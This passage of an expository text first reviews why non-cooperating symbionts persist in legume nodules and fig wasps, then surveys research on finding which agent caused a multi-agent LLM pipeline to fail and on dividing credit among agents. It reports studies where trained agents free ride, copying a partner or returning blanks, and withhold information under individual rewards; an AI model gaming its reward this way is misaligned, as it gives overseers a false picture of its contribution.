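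The need for a saturating reward depends on cooperators giving up a fixed amount. In the earlier model of *n* founders, a cooperator instead gave up a fifth of its reward, and both types persisted in three-founder modules even though the reward rose linearly. Cooperators gave up more when their partners also cooperated, which had the same effect as a reward that levels off. Saturation is therefore necessary in Steidinger and Bever's model, but other rules for what symbionts receive or give up can replace it.

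Christian and Bever's model, which extends Bever's model of mingled fungi, reaches coexistence without any modules. Both symbionts again receive some carbon, here called construction carbon (*C*c), before the plant can judge them. The plant then sends further carbon, *C*a, preferentially to the mutualist, and the fidelity, *f*, is again the fraction of it that the poorer symbiont cannot reach. The carbon available to each is

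mutualist: *C*c + *C*a

poorer symbiont: *C*c + (1 − *f*)*C*a

Helping the plant reduces the mutualist's maximum birth rate, *b*, by a fraction *s*, and both types die at a rate *d*. Coexistence is possible if *s* is above zero and

*f* > *bs*/(*b* − *d*)

With invented values of 1 for *b*, 0.2 for *d* and 0.2 for *s*, the fidelity must exceed 0.25. The poorer symbiont then competes better for construction carbon, because it uses no resources to help the plant, and the mutualist competes better for the carbon that follows. Both persist when the plant sends an intermediate amount of carbon preferentially. *Preferential allocation of benefits and resource competition among recipients allows coexistence* (Ghosh, Reuman and Bever, 2022) later combined the same two processes, selective feeding and competition for what the host supplies.

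In this model, poor symbionts live on resources that every host must provide up front. A non-fixer alone in a nodule would do the same, because the plant builds the nodule before any nitrogen arrives.

### New cheats in every generation

Poor symbionts may also persist without any advantage, if mutation keeps producing them. Suppose a fraction *u* of cooperators' offspring become cheats through new mutations, and cheats leave a fraction *s* fewer offspring than cooperators do. While cheats are rare, their frequency settles near

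*q* = *u*/*s*

where selection removes them as fast as mutation adds them. Geneticists call this mutation-selection balance.

*Why mutualist partners vary in quality* (Jandér and Steidinger, 2017) applied the idea to the pollen-free wasps of four Panamanian fig species. Rare mutations could account for the few pollen-free wasps in the three species with strong sanctions, according to the Smithsonian Tropical Research Institute's *Is it sometimes OK to cheat?* (2017). Most of those wasps were probably daughters of pollinators. The fourth species punishes cheats less severely, and the researchers concluded that pollen-free wasps there gain enough by skipping pollination to become more common. A wasp without pollen may, for example, fly farther because she carries less weight.

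Multiplying *q* by *s*, using the earlier figures for pollen-free wasps and sanctions, gives a rough estimate of the mutation rate each species would need. The rate is 0.25 to 0.56% in the three species with stronger sanctions and about 1.7% in *Ficus popenoei*. Unless *F. popenoei* wasps mutate several times as often as the others, something else must be raising their number of cheats, as Jandér and Steidinger concluded.

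But that something else could be sharing. If a pollen-free wasp escapes all punishment whenever she shares a fig with another wasp, her average loss in *F. popenoei* is only about 2%, because so few of its wasps are alone in a fig. The required mutation rate then falls to about 0.12%, and the rates for the other three species range from 0.06 to 0.40%. Mutation and sharing together could therefore produce the frequencies in all four species, even if skipping pollination brought no benefit. This estimate, like the earlier one of average losses, assumes whole-fig sanctions in all four species. Even these lower mutation rates would be high for damage to a single gene, but they are more plausible if faults in many different genes can stop a wasp from carrying pollen.

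Steidinger and Bever also used published fig data, and their model's predictions came close to the observed proportion of non-pollinating wasps. Figs may well meet their condition, since one pollinator seems to secure most of a fig's supply. But they offered the comparison as an illustration, and the mutation explanation is compatible with the same few frequencies. Family records would better distinguish the two explanations. Most pollen-free wasps should have mothers that carried pollen if mutation maintains the cheats, whereas the trait should run in families for many generations if an inherited advantage maintains them.

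A family tree of rhizobial strains gives similar evidence. The Molecular Ecologist's *Microbial mutualists parted ways with this host plant* (2020) describes a survey by Gano-Cohen, Wendlandt and colleagues of 85 *Bradyrhizobium* strains associated with *Acmispon strigosus*. Strains that could not fix nitrogen or form nodules were scattered among fully working ones across the tree, and had lost those abilities independently many times. Long-lasting evolutionary branching should instead have left an old lineage of non-fixers, separate from the fixers.

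The pattern suggests that non-fixing strains arise by mutation, may flourish for a while and then disappear. It doesn't show whether they benefit during that time, though sharing a nodule could be one way they do. The sampling may also make these strains seem shorter-lived than they are, because a strain that stopped forming symbioses and thrived elsewhere in the soil might not turn up near this plant's roots.

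### Other hosts and other strains

A strain that is useless to one legume may do well on another. Suppose two host species are equally common, and a strain leaves only a tenth as many descendants as its rivals on the first. It still matches them overall if it leaves 1.9 times as many on the second. A researcher who sampled only the first host would find a poor strain that that host's sanctions had apparently failed to remove.

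Wendlandt and colleagues' greenhouse experiment with *A. strigosus* gives this idea mixed support. How much strain CW01 helped the plant depended on the host line, but its success in the nodules did not. Strains 2 and 187 helped none of the lines, so this idea could explain their persistence only if they thrive on some other host.

Hosts may also differ in how strictly they discriminate against cheats. In their 2014 model of coexisting hosts, Steidinger and Bever assumed that discriminating has some disadvantage for the host. Once discriminating hosts have made cheats rare, hosts that don't discriminate do better and spread, and the cheats recover. Poor symbionts would then persist because of these less strict hosts nearby, even if no two strains ever shared a module.

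Competition between strains might also help poor symbionts persist. One strain can use up carbon that another needs, or interfere with it directly, for instance by releasing a toxin. A strain that does either well might spread even if it fixes little nitrogen. Montoya and colleagues found that a strain's success in starting nodules depended about as much on which other strain was present as on its own qualities. Some of these effects followed a consistent ranking, but others were specific to particular pairs. A poor strain might therefore persist where it happens to compete well against the other strains present.

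Researchers can test whether a non-fixing strain persists because its partner protects it from sanctions or because it competes well by pairing it with different strains. If the partner's nitrogen protects it, it should do best with the partner that fixes the most. If it succeeds by competing, it should do best with the weakest competitor, however much nitrogen that competitor fixes. CW01's success alongside strain 138 fits the second pattern.

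### When fertiliser hides the difference

Sanctions that respond to nitrogen may fail if the plant gets nitrogen from another source. In *Nitrogen fertilization nullifies host sanctions against non-fixing rhizobia* (2025), Fronk, Ortiz-Barbosa and colleagues tested this in *Lotus japonicus*. They grew 280 plants, each with a normal strain, a near-isogenic non-fixer, an equal mixture of the two, or no bacteria. Plants in each group received one of four nitrogen compounds or no added nitrogen.

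After seven weeks, the team crushed nodules and counted the colonies of each strain. Among plants given the mixture, unfertilised ones favoured the fixing strain, while fertilised ones favoured neither. The fertilised plants also formed miniature nodules that held few bacteria of either kind, so the non-fixer lost its disadvantage but gained little. In the field, this could slow the loss of non-fixers from the soil, but they would not spread unless they benefited from not fixing.

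The evidence on discrimination comes from few nodules. Fronk and colleagues cultured two nodules from each of four plants per treatment, so at most eight nodules represent the unfertilised plants with both strains. They compared the fixing strain's share of the nodules with its share of the original mixture. This test could detect discrimination at some point between infection and harvest, but could not show whether the plant had acted within shared nodules or between separate ones.

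Other experiments disagree about how fertiliser affects sanctions. *Efficiency of partner choice and sanctions in Lotus* (Regus, Gano and colleagues, 2014) reported that nitrogen altered neither partner choice nor sanctions, whereas Kiers found that nitrate made soybean sanctions more severe. In *How do less expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions*, nitrate removed the difference in nodule size between a mediocre strain and a better one, but it also reduced the mediocre strain's stores of polyhydroxybutyrate, a carbon reserve that rhizobia keep inside nodules. Measuring only nodule size would have suggested that the sanction had gone. Differences in the amount of nitrogen and the species may also explain some of the disagreement.

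### Which predictions field data have tested

Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from greenhouses and simulations. The table lists what each explanation predicts for wild populations and how far the studies described here have tested that prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter in shared modules | Poor symbionts are commoner where more partners share a module | Four fig species show a weak trend that could be chance. The lupine survey found shared nodules common, which shows an opportunity but no benefit |
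| Recurrent mutation | Cheats are rarer where sanctions are stronger, and arise repeatedly | Wild fig wasps fit the first part, and the *Bradyrhizobium* family tree fits the second |
| Success on other hosts | A strain that fails on one host thrives on another nearby | Greenhouse tests on four lines of one species |
| Competition between strains | Success depends on which rivals are present | Greenhouse pairings |
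| Nitrogen in the soil | Poor strains decline more slowly in fertile soil | Greenhouse experiments, with conflicting results |

Mutation has the best support from the field, but it is also the easiest explanation to support, because mutations that disable nitrogen fixation are bound to occur. It is harder to establish whether non-fixers are more common than mutation alone would make them. For rhizobia, that would require estimating how often fixing strains lose the ability and how many descendants non-fixers leave in the field.

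Testing whether mixed nodules protect poor strains requires a different study. Researchers could sample one legume species at sites with sparse and dense populations of rhizobia, and record how many nodules are mixed and how many strains are ineffective at each site. If mixed nodules protect poor strains, those strains should be more common where more nodules are mixed, even after allowing for differences in soil nitrogen. The effect should also be stronger in a legume that punishes whole nodules, as pea seems to, than in one like *Mimosa*, where non-fixers die while fixers in the same nodule stay healthy.

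## Finding which AI model caused a pipeline to fail

Developers who build a system from several AI models often have a problem like that of a plant with a mixed nodule, because they can measure only the models' combined result. Unlike the plant, they can keep a written record of what each model did. Finding the component and the step responsible for a failure, which researchers call failure attribution, is still difficult, partly because people disagree about what "responsible" means.

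In a pipeline, several AI models each do part of a task and together produce one outcome. Most of the research is on large language models set up as agents, which can search the web, run code or use other tools as well as write text. Usually one agent acts at a time, so the record of a run, called a log or trace, is a numbered list of steps.

### One failed run

In a hypothetical pipeline of four agents, a planner divides a question into tasks, a retriever looks up information, a writer drafts an answer, and a checker approves the draft or sends it back. The developer scores only the final answer.

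A user asks what a museum will charge two adults and two children this Sunday. The correct answer is £42, but the run goes like this:

1. The planner tells the retriever to find the museum's ticket prices and the writer to add them up.
2. The retriever returns a page dated last year, which lists £12 for an adult and £6 for a child.
3. The writer adds up four tickets and drafts an answer of £36.
4. The checker confirms the sum and approves the draft.

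The retriever returned the wrong prices, but the planner's request didn't specify current ones, the writer didn't account for the date on the page, and the checker tested the arithmetic without looking at the source. If any of the four had done its job better, the answer could have been £42, so the developer can't tell from the score alone which one to blame.

An AI agent can fail silently, and the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later, whereas an ordinary program may stop with an error message at the point of failure (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds that an error can pass from agent to agent until its origin is hard to find.

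Rerunning the pipeline is of limited help because agents behave differently from run to run. Suppose the developer corrects the retriever's step, runs the rest again and gets the right answer, £42. If the uncorrected pipeline gets the right answer four times in ten, one success is weak evidence that the correction mattered. The developer would need to compare many runs with the correction to many without it.

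### Two definitions of the responsible step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define responsibility through an imagined correction. They replace one mistaken action with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone and let the later steps adjust. If the run would now succeed, the mistake was a "decisive error". A run can contain several, so they choose the earliest. If *Z* is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, the responsible step is

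the smallest *t* for which *Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run corrected at *t*) = 0

In the museum run, this is the retriever's step. Correcting the checker would also reverse the failure, but the checker acts later. Someone who considers the planner's vague instruction a mistake would choose step 1 instead. The definition cannot settle that disagreement because it can only be applied once people know which actions were mistakes.

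Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point at which the failure becomes inevitable:

the smallest *t* for which every feasible continuation after step *t* fails

After the retriever returns the old prices, the run can still succeed, because the checker can detect the old date and send the work back. Once the checker approves the draft, the run can no longer succeed. Under this definition, the fault therefore lies with the checker at step 4, rather than with the retriever at step 2 as in the first definition. The retriever would be at fault under both definitions if the later agents received only the prices, without the date, and could not start another search.

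The first definition identifies where the error began, and the second identifies where the last safeguard failed. A developer might reasonably want either, because repairing the retriever prevents this error, while a stricter checker might also catch errors that begin elsewhere.

Both definitions leave room for judgement. Zhang and colleagues let the later steps change so that they are correct, which, read literally, would make a harmless slip decisive. If the planner misspelled the museum's name and the retriever found the right museum anyway, correcting the spelling would "reverse" the failure as long as every later step also became correct. The definition makes more sense if later steps change only as far as the correction requires.

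The second definition has the opposite problem. Because a language model can produce almost any text, some continuation will nearly always reach £42, and failure would become inevitable only at the very end. Chen and colleagues avoid this by considering each agent's role. They treat an error as recoverable while a later agent has the job of catching it, and they hold that agent responsible if it misses the error. Whether the checker is responsible in the museum run therefore depends on its instructions. If the developer told it to check only the arithmetic, it is not responsible.

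Sometimes no single correction is enough. Suppose the writer also leaves out one child, so the answer is £30. Correcting only the prices gives £35, and correcting only the number of children gives £36. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose the correction that reduces the failure most. If the failure is measured in pounds, that makes the writer responsible by a margin of £1, but a score that treats every wrong answer alike would rate both corrections equally.

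### The first benchmark and its scores

Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from questions in GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of practical problems that require web searches and other tools. An algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled a separate team of agents for each question. The researchers also ran Magentic-One, a hand-designed system in which an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web browser agent. They kept the 184 runs that failed, which came from 127 systems.

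Three experts divided the logs among themselves and chose one responsible agent and one step for each failure. They were uncertain about 15 to 30% of their choices and discussed those until everyone agreed. The work took about 84 hours, or just under half an hour per log.

The team then tested three ways of giving the job to a language model:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
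- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then divides that half again until one step remains.

The table shows how accurate GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was when it also had the correct answer to the original question. Agent-level accuracy is the share of failures for which it named the right agent, and step-level accuracy is the share for which it named the exact step.

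| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |

Giving the model the whole log helped it identify the agent but not the step. On the generated systems, it did worse than chance at finding the step. Identifying the agent is also easier. Magentic-One has five agents, and its web browser agent made more decisive errors than any other, so a method that always picked that agent would be right at least a fifth of the time.

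The step-by-step method suits one definition better than the other. In the museum run, a model that detected the old date would stop at the retriever and never evaluate the checker. It would also stop at a harmless error if it misidentified that error as the cause.

The three methods almost never found the exact step in the longest hand-built logs, which ran from 93 to 130 steps, but they came close more often. The all-at-once method picked a step within five of the experts' choice in 43% of the hand-built runs, which could still save a developer much of the reading.

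Newer models do considerably better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on the same benchmark. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 67% of failures in the generated systems and the right step in 51%. In the hand-built system, it named the right agent in 82% of failures and the right step in 36%. GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step about as often, in 52% of failures in the generated systems and 36% in the hand-built one. In 2025, OpenAI's o1, then a strong reasoning model, found the right step in only 14% of the hand-built system's failures.

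The size of the change is uncertain. The newer percentages come from 63 generated and 28 hand-built runs, about half the benchmark, so a single hand-built run moves the hand-built score by 3.6 points. Who&When has also been public since 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on some of its labels.

### What each agent had in front of it

The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not everything they received. In the museum run, such a log would show that the checker approved, but not what instructions it had or whether it received the date on the page. A developer would need those details to tell whether the checker neglected its job. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from outputs alone.

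They built a benchmark called TraceElephant to measure how much the missing information helps. It contains 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, which repairs software. SWE-Agent is a single agent, so they treated its planning and tool-using parts as separate components. Each record includes the input to every step and background information such as the agents' instructions, tools and program code. The experts labelled the step at which failure became inevitable, so a correct answer on TraceElephant means something slightly different from a correct answer on Who&When.

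In the main experiment, GPT-4o could look up parts of the record as it worked. It also had the correct answer or, for the software tasks, the test results. The researchers then removed parts of the record.

| What GPT-4o received | Agent-level accuracy | Step-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
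| Full record and partial reruns | 67% | 33% |

The full record raised step-level accuracy by 13 percentage points from a baseline of 17%, which the paper reports as a 76% improvement. Adding inputs and metadata together raised accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains. That makes sense if a reader needs to know both what an agent saw and what its job was.

Partial reruns added less. The method proposes up to three suspect steps, replays the run as far as each one, and changes the agent's input to steer it away from the error. It then checks only the next three steps. Chen and colleagues stopped there because a corrected run often fails later for other reasons and chance differences build up. A good result therefore shows that the correction helped over those three steps, but doesn't establish that the whole run would have succeeded, as the Who&When definition requires, or that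 no later agent could have rescued the original run.

Early errors remained especially hard to find in Magentic-One. Step-level accuracy was 52% when the step that caused the failure was in the last third of the run, but 8% when it was in the first third. A mistaken plan may look sensible until a search based on it fails much later.

### Failures with more than one defensible cause

Both benchmarks assume that experts can agree on one responsible step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have no single right answer, because several strategies could have solved the task. One expert may expect an agent to search the web first and blame it for writing code instead, while another may accept the code and blame a later step.

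The MP-Bench benchmark preserves experts' disagreements about which steps caused a failure. Three experts independently read each of 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. They explained their reasons and described what the agent should have done. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16%, exactly two marked 28% and only one marked 56%.

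These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement about main causes. The experts could mark any number of steps, so one who blamed both the retriever and the writer would be counted as partly disagreeing with one who blamed only the retriever, even if both thought the retriever mattered most. TraceElephant's experts had to choose one step under a shared definition. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their first independent choices scored 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents. Agreement was well above chance, but many cases still needed discussion.

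MP-Bench collects several answers from a model, ranks the steps by how often they appear in those answers, and compares this ranking with the experts' ranking. It does not report agent-level or step-level accuracy. The measure, nDCG, gives each step credit according to how many experts marked it, and divides that credit by log₂(*k* + 1) for a step in position *k*. Dividing the total by the best possible total gives a score from 0 to 1.

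Suppose all three experts mark the retriever, two mark the checker and one marks the planner. A model that ranks the checker first, the retriever second and the planner third earns 2 + 3/1.58 + 1/2, or about 4.39. The ideal order earns 4.76, so the model's nDCG is 4.39/4.76, or about 0.92. If the benchmark accepted only the retriever, the model's first choice would score zero. But nDCG can give a poor ranking a high score, since even the reverse of the experts' order would score 0.79.

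On this measure for the top five steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 on hand-built systems, compared with 0.24 for random rankings, and 0.80 on generated systems, compared with 0.42. Combining one answer from each of three different models generally worked better than combining three answers from one of them, perhaps because different models detect different errors.

In and colleagues conclude that language models seemed bad at this task only because earlier benchmarks accepted just one answer. Their experiment cannot establish that, because it changed the models, the labels and the measure at the same time. Opus 5's results on Who&When, which accepts only one answer, suggest that better models explain some of the improvement. Scoring the same predictions both ways, with one accepted answer and with several, would show how much of the improvement comes from the measure.

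### Following an error through the log

A long log contains many small faults that did no lasting harm, and a model reading it may blame the most obvious one for the failure. Wang and colleagues designed DCFA to separate these faults from the decisive error by working out which steps depended on which.

A language model first lists every apparent fault. It then draws a graph in which an arrow connects an earlier step to a later one if the later step would not have happened without the earlier one and the earlier one was enough to bring it about. From this graph the model proposes a decisive error. A second stage follows the arrows forwards and backwards from that step and asks what would have happened if the agents had acted correctly. If *S*(*i*) is the similarity between the correct answer and the predicted answer once the first *i* steps are right, the credit for correcting step *i* is

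*S*(*i*) − *S*(*i* − 1)

The method does not rerun anything, so the credit depends on a language model's prediction. In the museum run, the retriever should get most of the credit if the model predicts that new prices would change the writer's sum. If the model treats the old sum of £36 as fixed, the credit could move to the writer. The checker would probably get little in either case, because the draft is already right when it reaches the checker.

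One of the Who&When failures involved several errors. The question concerned a missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. The web browser agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, and the orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9. At step 12 an assistant made up a solution, which led to the answer "k" instead of a backtick. DCFA estimated that correcting step 8 or 9 would partly repair the run, and that correcting step 12 would help most.

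Wang and colleagues tested DCFA with six language models and reported only step-level accuracy. On the generated systems in Who&When, DCFA averaged 44.8%, compared with 32.3% for ECHO, an earlier method that combines several analyses of a log. On the hand-built system, DCFA averaged 20.7% and ECHO averaged 16.7%, a difference of two or three runs out of 58. The second stage added less than three points to DCFA's overall average but raised the time per failure from about 32 to 300 seconds. DCFA also uses the correct answer, which a developer may not have once the pipeline is in use.

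The language model may matter more than the method. On the hand-built system, DCFA's best result was 24.1%, with GPT-5. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra reached 36% without a dependency graph, though they were tested on about half as many runs. Testing DCFA with these newer models would show whether the graph still helps.

Another approach is to train a small model on labeled failures. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) represents the steps and agents as two linked graphs and learns which patterns accompany an error. On the TracerTraj benchmark, its model identified the right agent in 81.0% of failures and the right step in 63.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general language model without this training, reached 54.3% and 32.7% on the same test.

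An automated process produced the labels in TracerTraj, partly by inserting errors into runs. Inserting an error makes its location certain, but artificial errors may be easier to recognise than those that agents make on their own. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested trained models on both kinds, using a method that ranks steps by the words and strings of characters they contain. On Who&When Pro, a collection of 6,257 failures with inserted errors, the method found the exact step 90.9% of the time. On the natural failures in TraceElephant, it did so 27.1% of the time, compared with 18.8% for ASCon. Who&When Pro also provided almost 29 times as many failures to learn from, so the gap between the two collections does not measure how much harder natural errors are to find.

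### Answers that a model encodes but does not give

Zheng and colleagues investigated why language models so often name the wrong step. A model might be unable to detect the error, or it might represent the right step internally but fail to give it as the answer. Testing this requires access to a model's internal activity, so they studied seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

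As a model processes a log, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every piece of text. The researchers took these numbers at the end of each step and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of them, to distinguish the step responsible for the failure from the others. Then, in logs not used for training, they picked the step with the highest probe score.

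The probes found the right step more often than the models' own answers did, a difference Zheng and colleagues call the "knows-but-won't-say" gap. For the largest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's step-level accuracy was 48% on the generated systems and 29% on the hand-built one, compared with 14% and 7% for the best of three ways of asking the model.

That name implies more than the probe can show. The probe learned from the experts' labels, while the model had to answer without such training. The probe could do well by learning that certain agents are usually to blame, or that responsible steps tend to contain certain kinds of text, even if the model had not identified what went wrong. This is a serious possibility because RecordRoute found many responsible steps from words and characters alone, without using a language model.

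A second experiment better supports the idea that models encode something they do not use. These models are transformers, which contain many attention heads, small units that pass information between parts of a text. The researchers looked for heads that tended to focus on the responsible step and for other heads that strongly influenced the model's answer. They then took a vote among the first group and added a signal for the winning step to the second group, a procedure they call grafting.

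Grafting improved step-level accuracy over the best prompting method in all 14 combinations of model and system type. For Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy rose from 14% to 30% on the generated systems and from 7% to 11% on the hand-built one. The signal came from the model's attention, so the model must have been processing the responsible step differently from the others. But the researchers still needed labelled failures to find the useful heads, and a model can attend to a step without judging it to be the cause.

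A fairer comparison would train a second classifier on the same logs using only each step's position, agent and wording. If it matched the probe, those features could explain the probe's success without assuming the model has hidden knowledge. If the probe did clearly better, the model's internal activity would contain information about the failure that those features miss.

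## Crediting each AI model for its part in a joint result

A developer can repair a pipeline by learning what went wrong in one run, but training its agents requires a reward for each agent after every run, including the successful ones. This training usually relies on reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for dividing one outcome into separate rewards. The simplest solution gives every agent the same score, much as a host might feed a whole nodule according to its total output.

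### Three ways to divide one score

Suppose a team *N* has *n* agents, and *v*(*S*) is the score that a group *S* of them would get without the others. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0.

Under a team reward, every agent receives the whole team's score:

*r*ᵢ = *v*(*N*)

Under removal credit, an agent receives what the team would lose without it:

*r*ᵢ = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, imagines the agents joining the team one at a time. An agent's reward is the average change in the score when it joins, taken over all possible orders:

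*r*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every group *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of agents in the group. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the agents in *S* come before *i*. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) explains that with two agents, the result is the average of what an agent achieves alone and what it adds to the other.

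The table applies the three rules to a team of two agents, A and B.

| What the agents can do | Team reward (A, B) | Removal credit (A, B) | Shapley value (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds alone and B adds nothing | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Either succeeds alone | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| They succeed only together | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |

When B adds nothing, the team reward pays it as much as A, while the other two rules pay only A.

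When either agent could succeed alone, removing one leaves the score at 1, so removal credit is zero for both. The Shapley value averages over both joining orders. Whichever agent joins first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets half. An operator who dropped every agent with no removal credit would drop both and have no working system. Dropping one and then measuring again would be safer.

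The Shapley value gives each of two agents half the credit whether the team needs both or could manage with either one alone, so removal credit is a better guide to whether the team can do without a particular agent. But Shapley shares always add up to what the team gained, which makes them useful for dividing a fixed payment.

The rules also differ greatly in how many runs they need. For *n* agents, a team reward needs one run, removal credit needs *n* + 1, and an exact Shapley value needs 2ⁿ − 1, one for every possible group. With four agents, that is 1, 5 and 15 runs, and with twenty, it is 1, 21 and more than a million. Agents' outputs vary, so a reliable estimate needs several runs of each group.

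### Removing an agent or replacing its message

Wolpert and Tumer proposed a form of removal credit for teams of learning agents in the early 2000s. Their difference reward compares the team's score with the score it would have had if one agent had taken a default action:

*D*ᵢ = *R*(all actions) − *R*(all actions, with *i*'s replaced by the default)

According to *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020), any action that raises an agent's difference reward also raises the team's score, but a suitable default action can be hard to choose. A variant called aristocrat utility avoids this choice by comparing the agent's action with the average over all its possible actions.

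These comparisons need an extra simulation for each agent. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) replaced the simulations with a critic, a neural network that learns to predict the scores. Its method, COMA, then compares the chosen action with the agent's other possible actions.

A language model's action may be a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to list. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, sample a few alternatives instead. Their method, C3, returns to the point where an agent wrote its message, substitutes each alternative in turn, and runs the rest of the pipeline. A message's credit is its average score minus the average score of the alternatives.

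In the museum example, suppose the retriever could have returned any of four pages, and the developer runs the rest of the pipeline four times with each. If the current price list leads to the right answer in three of its four runs and each of the other pages does in only one, the price list receives a credit of 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5.

The researchers tested these estimates on a team of two agents that solves mathematics problems, using the average of 16 fresh reruns per message as the reference. C3's rankings, based on four reruns per message, correlated with the reference rankings at 0.69, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same kind of data. Two independent sets of 16 reruns correlated with each other at 0.73, so C3 came close to the highest agreement the test could measure.

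Four reruns of each message can be enough to rank the messages fairly well, but not to measure any one message's credit precisely. With four messages, four reruns of each and a success rate of about one half, the paper's formula gives each credit a standard error of about 0.29. Halving that error would take four times as many reruns. Credit is even harder to measure in long chains. When the researchers split the reruns for the first agent's messages into two halves and ranked the messages from each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 in a two-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. In the longer chain, the first agent's choice of message made very little difference to the final score, so there was little to measure.

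### Agents that stop contributing

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists five recurring failures in training teams of language models. One is free riding under a shared reward, in which an agent contributes almost nothing but still receives equal credit.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, measured how much each agent's turn mattered in ReMA, a system where one agent plans and another carries out the reasoning. ReMA bases the credit for every turn on the final answer. The researchers stopped the model from attending to a given turn and measured how much the probabilities of the next output changed.

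Before training, both agents had substantial influence. After training, the reasoning agent had much less than the planner, and it often copied or summarised the planner's message or returned a blank. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. The drop is only three problems, but training should have raised accuracy. An instruction to avoid trivial replies narrowed the gap in influence and raised accuracy to 75.6%.

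Influence is an imperfect measure of contribution because an agent that misleads its partner also has a large influence. In ReMA, however, the blank and copied replies support the same conclusion.

The shared reward may not have been the main cause of the laziness. ReMA's training formula also divides the weight of each turn by the number of turns in the run. If one run reaches the right answer in two turns and another in four, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the first run and 1/4 in the second. Training therefore tends to reinforce short runs, and runs with a lazy agent were shorter early in training. Removing this division reduced the laziness but did not end it. The researchers' full method reached 78.4% on MATH500, but it also rewarded influential steps and taught the reasoning agent to discard bad work and restart, so the improvement does not show how much free riding had lowered the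 score.

### Teams that learn from one score

Other teams have improved under a shared score. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), Zarov, Course and colleagues trained a "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists it could hire, without estimating any agent's contribution. The average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work also rose, from 40% at the start to 67% by the end.

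A shared score still gives each agent a noisy signal. Suppose good work by one agent raises the team's chance of success from 50% to 60%. The expected difference would be twice its standard error after about 200 runs with the good work and 200 without it. Zarov and colleagues used large batches of runs to deal with this noise. They acknowledge a shared score may overrate or underrate some agents, and they do not know whether the method would work with hundreds of agents.

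Rewarding each agent for its own success can be much worse than rewarding the team. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, gave each of four agents a private number. The team succeeded if any agent submitted all four numbers in order. Agents trained on the team's success solved 93% of the problems, but agents rewarded only when they submitted the correct list themselves solved 13%. The second group increasingly waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually sent nothing. Sending a number helped only an agent's teammates, so the agent earned no reward for doing it.

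In another task, the agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit that any of them could find alone. The two kinds of reward worked about equally well here, because reports from teammates helped each agent reach the exit and earn its own reward. The experiments used small models and only one training run for each condition, but a gap of 80 percentage points in the number task is unlikely to be due to chance variation in training.

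Removal credit and the Shapley value would both have rewarded an agent for sending its number, so the result does not count against either. If all four agents cooperate, removing any one of them leaves every list incomplete, so removal credit gives each agent 1 and the Shapley value gives each 1/4. The individual reward failed because it rewarded an agent for its own answer but not for its contribution to the other agents' answers.

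### Whether separate credit trains better teams

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares removal credit with a shared reward in pairs of agents. In each pair, a Thinker works through a problem and a Solver gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the score the Solver gets alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver learns from a mixture of the pair's score and the score it gets alone.

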